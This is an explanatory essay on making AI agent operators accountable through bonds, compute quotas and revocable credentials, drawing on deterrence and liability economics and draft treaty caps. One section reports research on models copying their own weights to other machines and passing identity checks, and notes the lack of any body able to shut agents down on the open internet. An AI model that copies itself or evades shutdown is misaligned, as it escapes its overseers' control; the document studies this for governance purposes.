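# Bonds, compute quotas and revocable credentials as means of holding AI systems accountable

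## Why software that can be copied is hard to hold to account

Bonds, compute quotas and revocable credentials are three proposed ways to give the people who build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems something to lose when those systems cause harm. A bond is money or a guarantee that someone puts up in advance and forfeits if they break a stated obligation. A compute quota limits the computing power, or "compute", that a country, company or user may have. A credential is a licence, certificate or signed digital token showing that its holder may do something, and revoking it means withdrawing it before it expires. None of these devices is new. Building contractors have long posted bonds, and medical boards have long revoked doctors' licences.

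Interest in applying bonds, compute quotas and revocable credentials to AI has grown with the spread of AI agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes these agents as systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. Such an agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation it works for. When a human contractor cheats a customer, the customer can complain, sue or warn others, and that prospect keeps most contractors honest because they have a lasting identity and own something worth taking. Software that its operator can duplicate, restart and rename at almost no cost may have neither.

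### The deterrence condition

The economic analysis of deterrence goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which does not take obedience to the law for granted and asks what it costs to secure. In its simplest form the reasoning comes down to one inequality. A penalty deters misconduct when

p × L > G

where p is the probability that the wrongdoer is caught and penalised, L is what the authorities can then take away, and G is the gain from the misconduct. The inequality treats people as indifferent to risk, which they often are not, but it is the usual starting point.

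In principle, larger fines can make up for poor detection. If investigators catch one fraud in ten, legislators can multiply the fine by ten, and the expected loss will be the same as if every fraud were caught and punished with the original fine. This requires no extra investigators, but it works only on offenders who can pay the larger fine.

An operator who owns 10,000 dollars may run an agent able to do a million dollars of harm. A court may award the victims the full million, but it can collect at most 10,000. The operator can therefore lose no more than 10,000 dollars, even if the statutory fine is raised to ten million. Misconduct that brings in more than 10,000 dollars is profitable even if detection is certain. If the chance of detection is one in ten, misconduct that brings in more than 1,000 dollars is profitable on average.

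Lawyers call such an operator judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that the term covers any person or firm whose assets and liability insurance together fall short of what a court orders them to pay. Shavell's model concerns accidents, and carelessness may well be a more common source of harm from AI agents than fraud. Suppose a safety check costing 1,000 dollars would cut the chance of the million-dollar accident from two per cent to one. The check prevents 10,000 dollars of expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability), so it is worth its price. But it saves the operator with 10,000 dollars little more than 100 dollars in expected liability, so the operator skips it. The shortfall also affects whether the operator runs the agent at all. Shavell (2005) found that people whose assets match the harm they might cause engage in a risky activity only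 when its benefits exceed the expected harm, while people with too few assets engage in it too often. Shavell also examined a remedy similar to the bond, which is to require people to hold minimum assets or insurance before they start the activity.

A defendant who cannot pay poses a different problem from one who cannot be found, although legal scholars long used "judgment-proof injurer" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the two in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The distinction matters in the inequality because inability to pay lowers L, whereas disappearance lowers p. An operator can present either problem without the other. Copying can worsen both, depending on what is copied.

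### Three kinds of copying

The most ordinary kind of copying is starting more instances, or running copies, of a model. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) stress that each instance has its own context and behaves as a distinct entity. Extra instances increase what the operator can gain by cheating, but not what it can lose. If a thousand instances each cheat strangers out of 1,000 dollars, they bring in a million dollars, while the operator's assets are still the same 10,000 dollars. However, the instances often run on one account with one provider, which can stop them all at once.

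Outsiders have trouble telling how many separate parties are behind a group of instances. Systems that limit each person to one account rely on biometrics or social ties. Software has no body to scan, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, finds that no current standard guarantees that agents can be counted as distinct entities. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind them, or roughly 88 agents per person.

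Copying a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, to other hardware is more serious. Anyone who has the file and suitable machines can run the model without asking its developer, and neither the developer nor the original provider can shut that copy down. A model's size still gives some protection. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, explains that the largest models, some of which may have more than five trillion parameters, have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may have only a few billion parameters, and no company controls where they run.

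A human operator can already copy a model's weights, but it is less clear whether a model could copy itself unaided. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives results on eleven simplified tasks that represent parts of the process. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time by the summer of 2025. They did best at the early stages, obtaining money and compute, and worse at setting up a copy and keeping it running. The Institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself.

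Two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published newer results in October 2026. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the test was designed to succeed, because the researchers told the models to spread and left the target machines without passwords. That is a fair objection to any claim that models can already spread by themselves across defended networks, but it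 matters less for accountability, because an operator who wants copies beyond anyone's reach can give a model the same help.

An operator can escape a bad record without copying any file, by dropping the old identity and registering a new one. Economists call this whitewashing. It differs from a Sybil attack, in which one party runs many identities at once, for instance to write its own reviews. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice facing an agent with a good reputation. If it cheats, it loses the future business that its reputation would have brought and pays some direct cost to start again. Suppose the lost business is worth 300 dollars and a new account costs 20. Stealing 500 dollars is then profitable even if every customer hears of it. A longer record gives the agent more to lose, but customers also entrust it with larger sums that it could steal,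 so a longer record does not necessarily make an agent safer to deal with.

### Possible targets of a sanction

A penalty has to fall on someone: the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, or operator, who puts it into service and runs the agents built on it; the principal, who gives the instructions and usually benefits; or the agent itself. One company may fill several of these roles, and the operator with 10,000 dollars may well be both deployer and principal.

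Developers of the largest models are easy to find and have a lot to lose, but they are the least directly involved in any particular misdeed, and they cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Deployers are more directly involved. They can usually keep records of what their agents did and can switch the agents off, but many deployers are small, and the small ones are the most likely to be unable to pay a court judgment.

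Holding the principal accountable requires connecting the agent's act to a person or company. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding and compare it to the licence plate that ties a car to its driver. An intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only for legal action. The binding can also include more than one party. If an employee's agent does harm, the employee, the managers who reviewed the agent's work and the employer might share responsibility.

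An AI agent is not a legal entity, so it cannot be fined and owns nothing in law. Proposals to give agents a legal identity would change that, but for now an authority can take from an agent only what people have attached to it: a deposit, its access to services, and the machines it runs on.

Pommey (2026) shows that the way a penalty is divided among the responsible parties matters when some of them are judgment-proof, or unable to pay. This is an exception to a standard result in the economics of regulation, which holds that the division makes no difference. Where a principal hires an agent to take precautions and the agent may be unable to pay, the best regulation can require putting the whole penalty on the principal. Pommey's agents have some wealth. An AI agent has none, so it looks like the extreme case, and the argument for penalizing whoever is behind it is if anything stronger.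 However, that party may also be hidden or poor.

### What each lever makes costly

A bond raises L. Suppose the law required a bond of 100,000 dollars before anyone could deploy an agent capable of a million dollars of harm. The operator with 10,000 dollars would have to find the rest, stay out of the business, or buy a surety bond. The surety is a third party that promises to pay and then recovers the money from the party at fault, so it has a strong reason to scrutinize an operator from whom it might recover little. In digital systems, the operator can lock up a deposit (a stake) and lose part or all of it after a proven breach (slashing).

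A bond also makes each new name cost money. The inequality gives a rough minimum for the bond, which formal models refine. By that estimate, deterring a 500-dollar theft that is discovered one time in ten takes a bond of more than 5,000 dollars if the thief has nothing else to lose. On Moltbook, even a deposit of 100 dollars per agent would tie up about 8,800 dollars for the average human behind the agents. But if one bond covers any number of instances, it adds nothing to the cost of starting another thousand. Honest operators also have to lock up their money, a cost that Gatta and colleagues include in their model.

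A quota limits how much can run and leaves the penalty unchanged. Weights are easy to copy, but every running instance needs chips and electricity, so compute is a natural thing to ration. The ceiling can apply to the chips a country or company may hold, to the operations used in training a model (counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations) or to the capacity for running models afterwards. An operator with room for a hundred instances cannot run more by renaming them, so the thousand-instance fraud described above shrinks from a million dollars to 100,000. The quota does not control what those hundred instances do. Reid and colleagues list caps on resources, on the number of agents and on cumulative spending among the ways to contain agents that replicate without permission. They place the problem at the edge of what a deploying organisation can manage, which makes sense because one company's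 cap does not apply to a copy on another company's machines.

A credential limits what a copy can reach because relying parties, such as banks, websites and cloud providers, check it before dealing with its holder. An agent without one can still run, but it cannot open an account or rent a server that requires one. Chan and colleagues argue that restricting an agent's interactions restricts the damage it can do. They propose certificates that the issuer can revoke and that cover, among other things, the tools an agent may use and how much autonomy it has. But a digital token is itself data, and if an operator can copy it along with the agent, the duplicate passes for the original until the issuer revokes the token for both. Revocation can shut an open-weight model out of services, but it does not stop the model from running. Agents may also get past the identity checks that providers make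 before serving a customer, known as know-your-customer checks. The UK AI Security Institute includes passing them in its replication tests.

### Detection and the power to impose a loss

If nobody ever notices a breach, p is zero, and the operator gets the bond back at the end, whatever its size. For a bond to work, someone has to discover the misconduct, prove it to whoever holds the money, and have the authority to keep the money when the operator objects. A quota requires someone to count chips or measure use, and to be able to cut off the supply to a user who goes over the limit, but it doesn't require anyone to catch an agent cheating. Revocation requires an issuer that hears of the misconduct and relying parties, such as banks, that check the credential's current status and turn the holder away if it has been revoked.

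Identifying AI agents and shutting them down is manageable inside one company or on one platform, where a single body issues identities and controls the machines. On the open internet, Reid and colleagues observe, no central party has the authority to require identities or enforce a shutdown. Logs of what an agent did are of little use unless each entry can be reliably traced to that agent. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to the agents they host. People who host their own agents probably include many of the operators with the least to lose. They have no comparable issuer, and no other participant can make them find one.

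## Economic models of how large a bond must be

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, gave an early economic account of bonding. They asked how a government could pay law enforcers so that taking bribes would not be worthwhile. In their two-period model, an officer who takes a bribe risks losing the job, and a high enough wage in the second period makes that risk outweigh the bribe. If the bribe is $1,000 and supervisors catch one corrupt officer in five, the job must be worth at least $5,000 more than the officer's best alternative. The government can recoup the cost of these higher wages by charging recruits an entrance fee. A recruit who pays $5,000 to join, and earns it back in higher wages by staying honest, has in effect posted a bond.

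Becker and Stigler also proposed letting enforcers join victims in claiming compensation, which would give enforcers a reason to pursue offenders. A bond scheme could similarly pay part of each forfeited bond to whoever proves the breach. This would raise the chance of detection without changing the size of the bond.

### The smallest bond that deters

An AI operator faces much the same choice as the officer. Let G again be the gain from misconduct and p the chance that someone proves it. Let B be the bond and R everything else the operator would lose, such as assets that a court can reach and the profit on future business. For an operator that is indifferent to risk, misconduct does not pay when p × (B + R) is greater than G. Rearranging gives the minimum bond:

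B > G/p − R

Suppose an operator could gain 20,000 dollars from a fraud that has a one-in-four chance of being proved, and would lose 25,000 dollars of assets and future business if it were. To deter the fraud, the bond must exceed 20,000 / 0.25 − 25,000 = 55,000 dollars. If better monitoring doubles the chance of proof, the minimum drops to 15,000 dollars. Spending on detection can therefore greatly reduce the money that honest operators have to lock up.

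R is easy to overestimate. An operator that funds the bond from its own savings moves money from R to B without changing the total, so the bond helps only because the money is easier to seize. An operator that can vanish and come back under another name may not lose R at all. A regulator that cannot tell which operators might vanish would have to treat R as zero and require a bond of 80,000 dollars from every operator.

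Deterring carelessness requires a different calculation, because a careless operator gains only the cost of the precaution it skips. In the earlier example, a 1,000-dollar safety check would cut the chance of a million-dollar accident from two per cent to one. Under strict liability, an operator pays for every accident it causes, even if it was careful. The check therefore saves it one per cent of the amount it has at risk, which must exceed 100,000 dollars for the check to be worth the money. Under a negligence rule, an operator that took proper care owes nothing. The check then removes the whole two per cent chance of having to pay, so any amount above 50,000 dollars is enough. Shavell proved the general result that negligence rules induce proper care at a level of assets that is below the harm and too low for strict liability to do the same.

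The lower figure works only if whoever holds the bond can tell whether the operator ran the check, which for software requires logs that outsiders can trust. A bond of either size also doesn't stop people from running agents that do more harm than good. Even with the check, this agent causes 10,000 dollars of expected harm, and an operator with 100,000 dollars at risk expects to pay only 1,000 dollars of it. For the operator to take all of the harm into account, the full million dollars would have to be at risk.

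### New names and extra copies

Reputation is the part of R that software can shed most easily. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population whose members meet in random pairs. If both players cooperate, each gets one point. A player who cheats a cooperator gets two points and the victim loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything. When names are permanent and players stay long enough, everyone can cooperate, because players refuse to cooperate with a known cheat. If players can change names freely, a cheat can take the extra point and return as a newcomer.

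One way to deter cheaters from returning under new names is to treat newcomers badly. A newcomer that cooperates with a veteran and gets cheated ends up with minus one point instead of one. Taking a new name therefore loses a player two points, while cheating gains only one extra. Newcomers who accept this treatment for a while, or "pay their dues", are treated better later, but honest newcomers lose points too. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation than this one. Dues are like a bond that is never returned, so a refundable bond looks better, since an honest newcomer loses only the use of the money.

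Friedman and Resnick also designed an anonymous identifier that a person can obtain only once for each "arena", such as a group of related websites. It would suit the principals behind AI agents better than the agents themselves, because a principal with only one identifier could not escape a bad record by renaming its agent.

If operators can still obtain new identities, the total bond an operator would have to post depends heavily on whether the rule requires a flat sum per identity or a percentage of the value that people entrust to it. The table shows the total under each rule.

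| Operator's activity | Flat bond of $5,000 per identity | Bond of 10% of entrusted value |
|---|---|---|
| One identity handling $1 million | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| 1,000 identities handling $1,000 each | $5 million | $100,000 |
| 1,000 idle identities | $5 million | nothing |

The flat bond makes names expensive, but an operator can get round it by sending all its business through one name, so that a 5,000-dollar bond secures a million dollars. The percentage bond removes any gain from splitting or merging accounts, but idle names cost nothing, so an operator can use them to write fake reviews or keep them ready for a restart. The percentage bond also requires someone to measure how much people have entrusted to an agent, which is easy for a payment platform but much harder for an agent that gives advice or writes code. The obvious compromise is to require a modest flat sum for each name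 plus a percentage of the amount entrusted.

### How a better reputation can make cheating pay

Gatta and colleagues include both kinds of cost in their model. In each period an agent attracts a volume of business, v, on a scale from zero to one. The volume grows with the agent's average rating and the amount of evidence behind that rating. The agent then decides whether to work honestly or cheat.

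An honest agent that handles a volume v in a period earns a fee f on each unit. It must lock up a stake equal to a share s of that volume, and it forgoes a return of a on each unit locked up. Before subtracting what it spends on the quality of its work, it makes (f − a × s) × v in the period.

An agent that cheats takes a share θ of the value v entrusted to it and forfeits its stake, s × v. It also pays a re-entry cost k and begins the next period with a newcomer's small volume. Its immediate gain is (θ − s) × v − k.

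The discount factor, β, connects the periods. A dollar due next period is worth β dollars today, so a permanent income of one dollar a period is worth 1/(1 − β). In the full model, ratings change with every job and a computer has to find the agent's best strategy. Gatta and colleagues also solve a simpler limiting case, in which an agent's reputation stays where it is unless the agent cheats. Honesty then pays when

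(f − a × s) × v / (1 − β) ≥ (θ − s) × v − k + β × V₀

where V₀ is what a newcomer's position is worth. That value depends on whether the newcomer would itself work honestly or go on cheating.

A better reputation brings an agent more volume. Without a stake, each extra unit of volume adds θ to what the agent can steal and f/(1 − β) to the value of staying honest. If θ is larger, a better reputation increases the temptation to cheat, and the best-regarded agents are the most tempted. If f/(1 − β) is larger, because fees are high or the agent cares more about the future, a better reputation makes cheating less attractive.

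The stake required also depends on what happens to a cheat's account. Gatta and colleagues found that cheating is generally profitable at fewer levels of reputation when the cheat must start again from nothing than when it keeps its account with a lower rating. A platform that closes an account after a proven theft can therefore require a smaller stake than one that only lowers the account's rating.

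The stake also burdens honest agents. If a × s exceeds f, locking up the money costs more than the fee, and honest work loses money. A stake that large could increase cheating. Gatta and colleagues rule this case out by assumption and leave it for future work, but they find a milder effect within the model. Agents that stay honest put no more effort into their work as the stake rises, and may put in less. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

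### A worked example

Gatta and colleagues use baseline values of 0.7 for the theft share, 0.06 for the fee and 0.01 for a newcomer's volume. For illustration, suppose that the discount factor is 0.9, the capital cost is 0.02 per period, and the most reputable agent handles 100,000 dollars a period. That agent earns 6,000 dollars in fees and could steal 70,000. A newcomer handles 1,000 dollars.

Suppose re-entry costs 0.05, or 5,000 dollars. Without a stake, staying honest is worth 60,000 dollars to the top agent (6,000 dollars a period, times ten). Stealing once and then working honestly under a new name is worth 70,000 − 5,000 + 540 = 65,540 dollars, where the 540 is the discounted value of a newcomer's fees. So the top agent steals, as does any agent with more than about 45 per cent of the top agent's volume.

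A stake of about 6,900 dollars, or 6.9 per cent of the entrusted value, makes honesty and theft equally profitable. Without a stake, theft is more profitable by 5,540 dollars, but the stake has to be larger than that because locking up the money also makes honesty less profitable. Smaller agents have less to steal and would pay the same 5,000 dollars to return, so a stake of 7 per cent is enough at every level of reputation.

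If re-entry is free, newcomers are the main problem, because a newcomer can steal 700 dollars, come back under another name and steal 700 again in the next period, while an honest newcomer earns only 60. A stake of S dollars deters this when 700 − S is no more than 60 − 0.02 × S. The minimum is 640/0.98, or about 653 dollars, which is 65.3 per cent of what the newcomer handles. (An agent whose record is clearly worse than a newcomer's would restart whatever the stake, but it handles very little.) At the same percentage, the top agent would have to lock up 65,300 dollars, which would cost it 1,306 of its 6,000 dollars in fees every period, even though a stake of about 18 per cent would be enough to keep it honest.

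A small flat charge greatly changes the result. If re-entry costs 640 dollars, a newcomer can no longer live on repeated theft, and a stake of a little over 12 per cent is enough for the whole market. This is a good argument for combining a charge per name with a percentage stake.

None of these percentages should go straight into a regulation, because they depend on the assumed discount factor and cost of capital. With the 5,000-dollar re-entry cost, the required stake rises from 7 per cent to 39 per cent if the discount factor is 0.8, and falls to zero if it is 0.95. If capital costs 10 per cent a period, even a stake equal to everything the agent could steal would fail, because holding it would cost 7 per cent of volume and the fee is only 6 per cent.

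The model also assumes that every theft forfeits the stake. If customers always abandon a thief but proof good enough to seize the stake exists only half the time, the 7 per cent rises to about 18 per cent. If proof exists less than about one time in five, no stake works, because each staked dollar costs an honest agent 20 cents over its lifetime, more than a thief expects to forfeit. All these calculations also assume that the operator or agent responds to incentives, which researchers have begun to test with collateral in simulated transactions.

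### Whose money is at risk

These models describe the simplest kind of bond, a deposit of the operator's own money that can be forfeited. It deters the operator directly, but the operator cannot use any of the money for other purposes while it is on deposit.

The deposit can be compute instead of money. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) suggests "compute bonds", in which agents deposit GPU-hours (time on AI chips) or credits for running a model, and forfeit them if they violate a contract or fail a later audit of their reliability. The paper leaves the detailed design for later. If anyone can buy compute freely, such a bond differs little from cash, except that its value is likely to fall as chips improve. It would be a stronger deterrent under a compute quota, because the operator could not freely buy back what it had lost.

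With a surety bond, the operator pays a premium instead of posting the full sum. An operator with 10,000 dollars that obtains a 100,000-dollar bond still has only 10,000 to lose, so any further deterrence must come from the surety, through the premium it charges, the conditions it sets and its right to refuse a bond.

In Shavell's analysis of liability insurance, compulsory full insurance leads customers to take proper care if insurers can observe that care and set premiums accordingly. If insurers cannot observe it, a fully insured customer in the model takes no care, which is worse than if the customer were uninsured with a few assets at risk. The effect should be weaker with a surety bond, because the surety keeps its claim against the operator, but that claim is worth little if the operator has no money. The model also explains why such cover has to be compulsory. If someone with 30,000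 dollars might cause 100,000 dollars of harm, seven-tenths of their premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

The proposed AI risk bonds are bonds in the financial sense, meaning loans from investors. They are modelled on catastrophe bonds, which pass the cost of natural disasters to capital markets. An AI developer would issue the bond, and the investors' money would stay in escrow. If an event defined in the contract occurred, some or all of the money would go to the victims. Otherwise the investors would get it back with interest.

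Investors would therefore lose the money after an accident, and the developer would pay for the risk through higher interest. If investors think there is a two per cent chance each year of losing an entire 10-million-dollar bond, they will want about 200,000 dollars a year on top of ordinary interest. A developer that convinces them it has halved the risk saves about 100,000 dollars a year. This gives developers a reason to reduce risk only if investors can tell careful developers from careless ones, and the proposal relies on accredited auditors to help them do so.

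Developers would also write their own definitions of the event that triggers payment. According to the proposal, investors would demand more interest when a definition is vague, lenient or too narrow. That makes sense for vague definitions, but it seems wrong for narrow ones. Investors lose money when the event happens, so they should accept less interest if the definition is so narrow that the event will hardly ever happen. Potential victims would want a broad definition, but they have no part in the contract, so a regulator would probably have to write the definition.

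### A bond that caps liability

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, include a bond in a scheme for deciding whether an AI agent may run. The people affected by the agent pledge units of a special currency for or against it. If enough of them support it, the deployer receives a signed licence for a fixed amount of compute. The deployer must place a bond in escrow beforehand. If an auditor or a similar body finds that the agent did harm, and the finding survives any appeal, the deployer forfeits the bond to people the agent harmed.

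In return, the deployer's liability is capped at the amount of the bond as long as the agent stays within the terms of its authorisation. Outside those terms, the deployer's liability is unlimited. Chandra and colleagues offer this cap as a reason for deployers to accept outside control.

Capping liability at the bond can recreate the judgment-proof problem for companies that could have paid. Suppose an agent is worth 50,000 dollars to its deployer and has a 10 per cent chance of doing a million dollars of harm. The expected harm is 100,000 dollars, so the agent should not run, and a wealthy deployer facing full liability would not run it. If liability is capped at a bond of 200,000 dollars, the same deployer expects to lose only 20,000 and will want to run it. The bond would have to exceed 500,000 dollars to deter the deployer. Chandra and colleagues do not give a formula for the size of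 the bond. As a safeguard, people can see the bond before they pledge and may take a large one as a sign of the deployer's confidence. This helps only if they have a fair idea of how much harm the agent could do.

Compensation goes only to harmed people who had pledged against the agent. A bystander who had never heard of the agent, or who had trusted and supported it, would get nothing. Payment also depends on human judgement. Chips can confirm which model ran and how much compute it used, but Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that hardware cannot establish whether the result was harmful. They consider the scheme suitable only where a credible body can decide whether harm occurred.

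### The advantage of rich incumbents

Large companies can post bonds more easily than small ones. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that financial requirements may keep people with few assets out of activities they ought to be able to pursue. The 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about 100,000 dollars, because accidents are rare. Anyone willing to pay 100,000 dollars for the risk should be able to run such a plant, but a rule that requires two million dollars in assets excludes some of them. Friedman and Resnick raise a similar concern about entry fees, which exclude participants who stand to gain little, even when admitting them costs nothing.

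The formula for the minimum bond makes the bias worse. It subtracts whatever else the operator has to lose, so an established company with a valuable business needs a smaller bond than an unknown start-up planning the same activity. Incumbents would favor this rule, though it is also correct for deterrence.

Surety bonds and insurance are a partial remedy because a small operator pays only a premium. If insurers judge the risk accurately, the owner of the chemical plant pays about 100,000 dollars instead of posting two million. But a surety that knows little about a new AI company may demand collateral or turn it away. Percentage stakes are also easier for small operators to meet. In the worked example, even the 65 per cent stake costs a newcomer only 653 dollars.

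*Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) suggests two ways to limit the power of wealthy participants in a system where agents stake tokens tied to their identities. One is a cap on how much any one entity can stake for voting power, and the other is a penalty that takes a larger share from large holders. Both ideas are untested, and an operator could evade both by dividing one large stake among a hundred copies of an agent, each below the cap and subject to the lowest penalty rate. The rules would work only if someone could establish that the same party was behind all hundred.

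It seems that bonds will exclude some honest operators, and that regulators should therefore keep them no larger than deterrence requires. But the requirement is meant to exclude people who cannot cover even the expected harm of their activity.

### Harm too large for any bond

Some harms are larger than anyone's wealth. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $200 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause $1 billion in damage. An AI system that helped cause a pandemic could do far more damage. Real bonds have sometimes failed to cover much smaller costs.

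A bond can deter without covering the whole loss, as the 1,000-dollar safety check showed, but this helps less when disasters are rare. Suppose a precaution costs a developer a million dollars a year and reduces the annual chance of a 100-billion-dollar disaster by one in 20,000. It prevents five million dollars of expected harm a year, so it is well worth the cost. But the developer will take it voluntarily only if it stands to lose more than 20 billion dollars in a disaster (one million times 20,000). Few companies could post that much, and a disaster on that scale might leave nobody able to collect it.

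A more practical approach is to make the developer forfeit the bond for skipping a required precaution. If the developer saves a million dollars by skipping a test, and inspectors catch half of those who skip it, a bond of just over two million is enough to deter it. The forfeiture also comes before any disaster. This works only if the regulator knows which precautions matter, a limit Shavell identifies in safety regulation generally. For the most capable AI systems, that knowledge is still incomplete. Shavell notes that criminal penalties could deter people who have too little money for financial penalties to work, although prosecutors would need an identifiable person to charge.

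The proposal for AI risk bonds covers only the failures of present-day systems. Chandra and colleagues also exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their bond scheme. For those cases they rely on a separate safety ceiling on the agent's compute, which applies regardless of the bond's size or how many people support the agent.

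## How a compute quota would be set and shared out

A ceiling on compute does not depend on what an operator can afford to lose, so it can apply to harms that no bond would cover. It works only if someone can ration compute, which is impossible with software. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual argument that compute is different, based on four properties. Large AI projects are detectable, because they often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that an owner can stop other people from using them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. They are quantifiable, since officials can count chips and the operations they perform. And a handful of firms dominate the key steps in making them, such as chip design and the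 lithography that prints the circuits.

Production of AI chips is still concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of AI computing power, and Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. However, only large installations are easy to detect. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick for AI hardware, fit into two servers, which an inspector would have little chance of finding in an ordinary office.

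### What a quota can limit

A quota can limit chips, training operations, running capacity or the number of requests a user may send. An operator can be well within one of these limits and far over another.

A limit on chips is the easiest to check, because hardware usually stays in one place. It has to cover rented chips as well as owned ones, or operators will avoid it by renting. It also needs a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, since one new chip may have the computing power of several old ones.

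For a training run, the amount of computation is

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of that. A thousand H100s running for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, then perform

1,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

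Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per run, the developer would have to stop each run after about 29 days. It could then start another, fitting in twelve a year. A cap per run restrains how capable any one model becomes, but it does little to limit a developer's total training.

Running capacity matters most for the problem of copying. The number of instances that can run at once is

instances = running capacity ÷ capacity each instance needs

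An operator with a quota of 1,000 chips, each able to run 20 agents, can run at most 20,000 agents, no matter how many copies of the weights it makes.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used the same method to estimate how many agents the world could run. They estimated how many chips could be made from projected memory supplies from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents per chip. This gave about 1.9 billion agents with an efficient model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only tens to hundreds of millions with the most capable models. An operator can therefore run more copies on the same chips by switching to a model that needs less compute. Epoch AI expects that, if present trends continue, a shortage of capacity will push everyday users toward such models anyway.

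To turn a limit on chips into a limit on agents, a regulator would need to know how many agents each chip can support. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measures something similar by replaying recorded coding sessions to find how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. The figure will vary with the model and the software, so a regulator could not use one number for everybody.

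A limit on requests, or rate limit, applies when an agent contacts a service, so enforcing it doesn't require finding the chips the agent runs on. A bank can hold a customer to 100 requests an hour whether the customer's agents run in a declared data centre or on a hidden machine. But the number of requests is a poor measure of harm, because a single request can move a million dollars.

### The caps in a draft treaty

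International treaties have long set limits of this kind, and AI researchers have proposed using them for compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues later drafted an agreement with specific numbers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and they want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building it.

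The table gives their three limits on training, and how long two sets of H100s would take to reach each one at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Limit | Rule | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Any run above this needs advance approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of an existing model above this | 6 months | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training run above this | 5 years | 29 days |

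Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the first limit, which assumes that the chips run at nearly full speed.

A separate hardware limit would require any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, to be in a declared facility under monitoring. This is meant to make a large illegal run too slow on unmonitored chips. A run that took five years would be slow enough, but one that took six months might not be. The draft also sets the 10²³ limit per run, so a developer could try to improve an existing model through a series of smaller runs unless the authorities added them together. Developers could not lower the count by using less precise numbers, because an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

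These caps are far below current practice. Epoch AI put the largest known training run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the main cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low number partly to allow for more efficient training methods.

The draft would do little about an operator whose agents cheat customers, because it lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues note that controls on running models would be more invasive. Their training caps are the same for everyone, so they don't have to be shared out, unlike a quota on running capacity. The rule for sharing out that quota affects whether it can be used to discipline anyone.

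### Dividing a fixed total

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 chips' worth of running capacity to divide among ten operators. Equal shares give each operator 100. If seven of them need only 20 and the other three could each use 300, then 560 chips sit idle even though three operators could use more. A rule called max-min fairness avoids this waste by making the smallest shares as large as possible without giving anyone more than they can use. The seven get 20 each and the other three get about 287. Under either rule, the regulator has to know which companies belong to the same operator, since an operator that registers ten companies can collect ten shares.

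Under an administrative grant, an official decides how much compute each operator gets. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme et al., 2026) describes the difficulties with this inside Google, where planners traditionally assigned chips to business units every three or six months. The planners knew the company's goals but not the details of each project, and the engineers who knew those details didn't know how their project ranked against others. A regulator dealing with rival companies would know even less than Google's planners. But a grant has one big advantage for accountability, because the official can give less compute to an operator whose agents have done harm.

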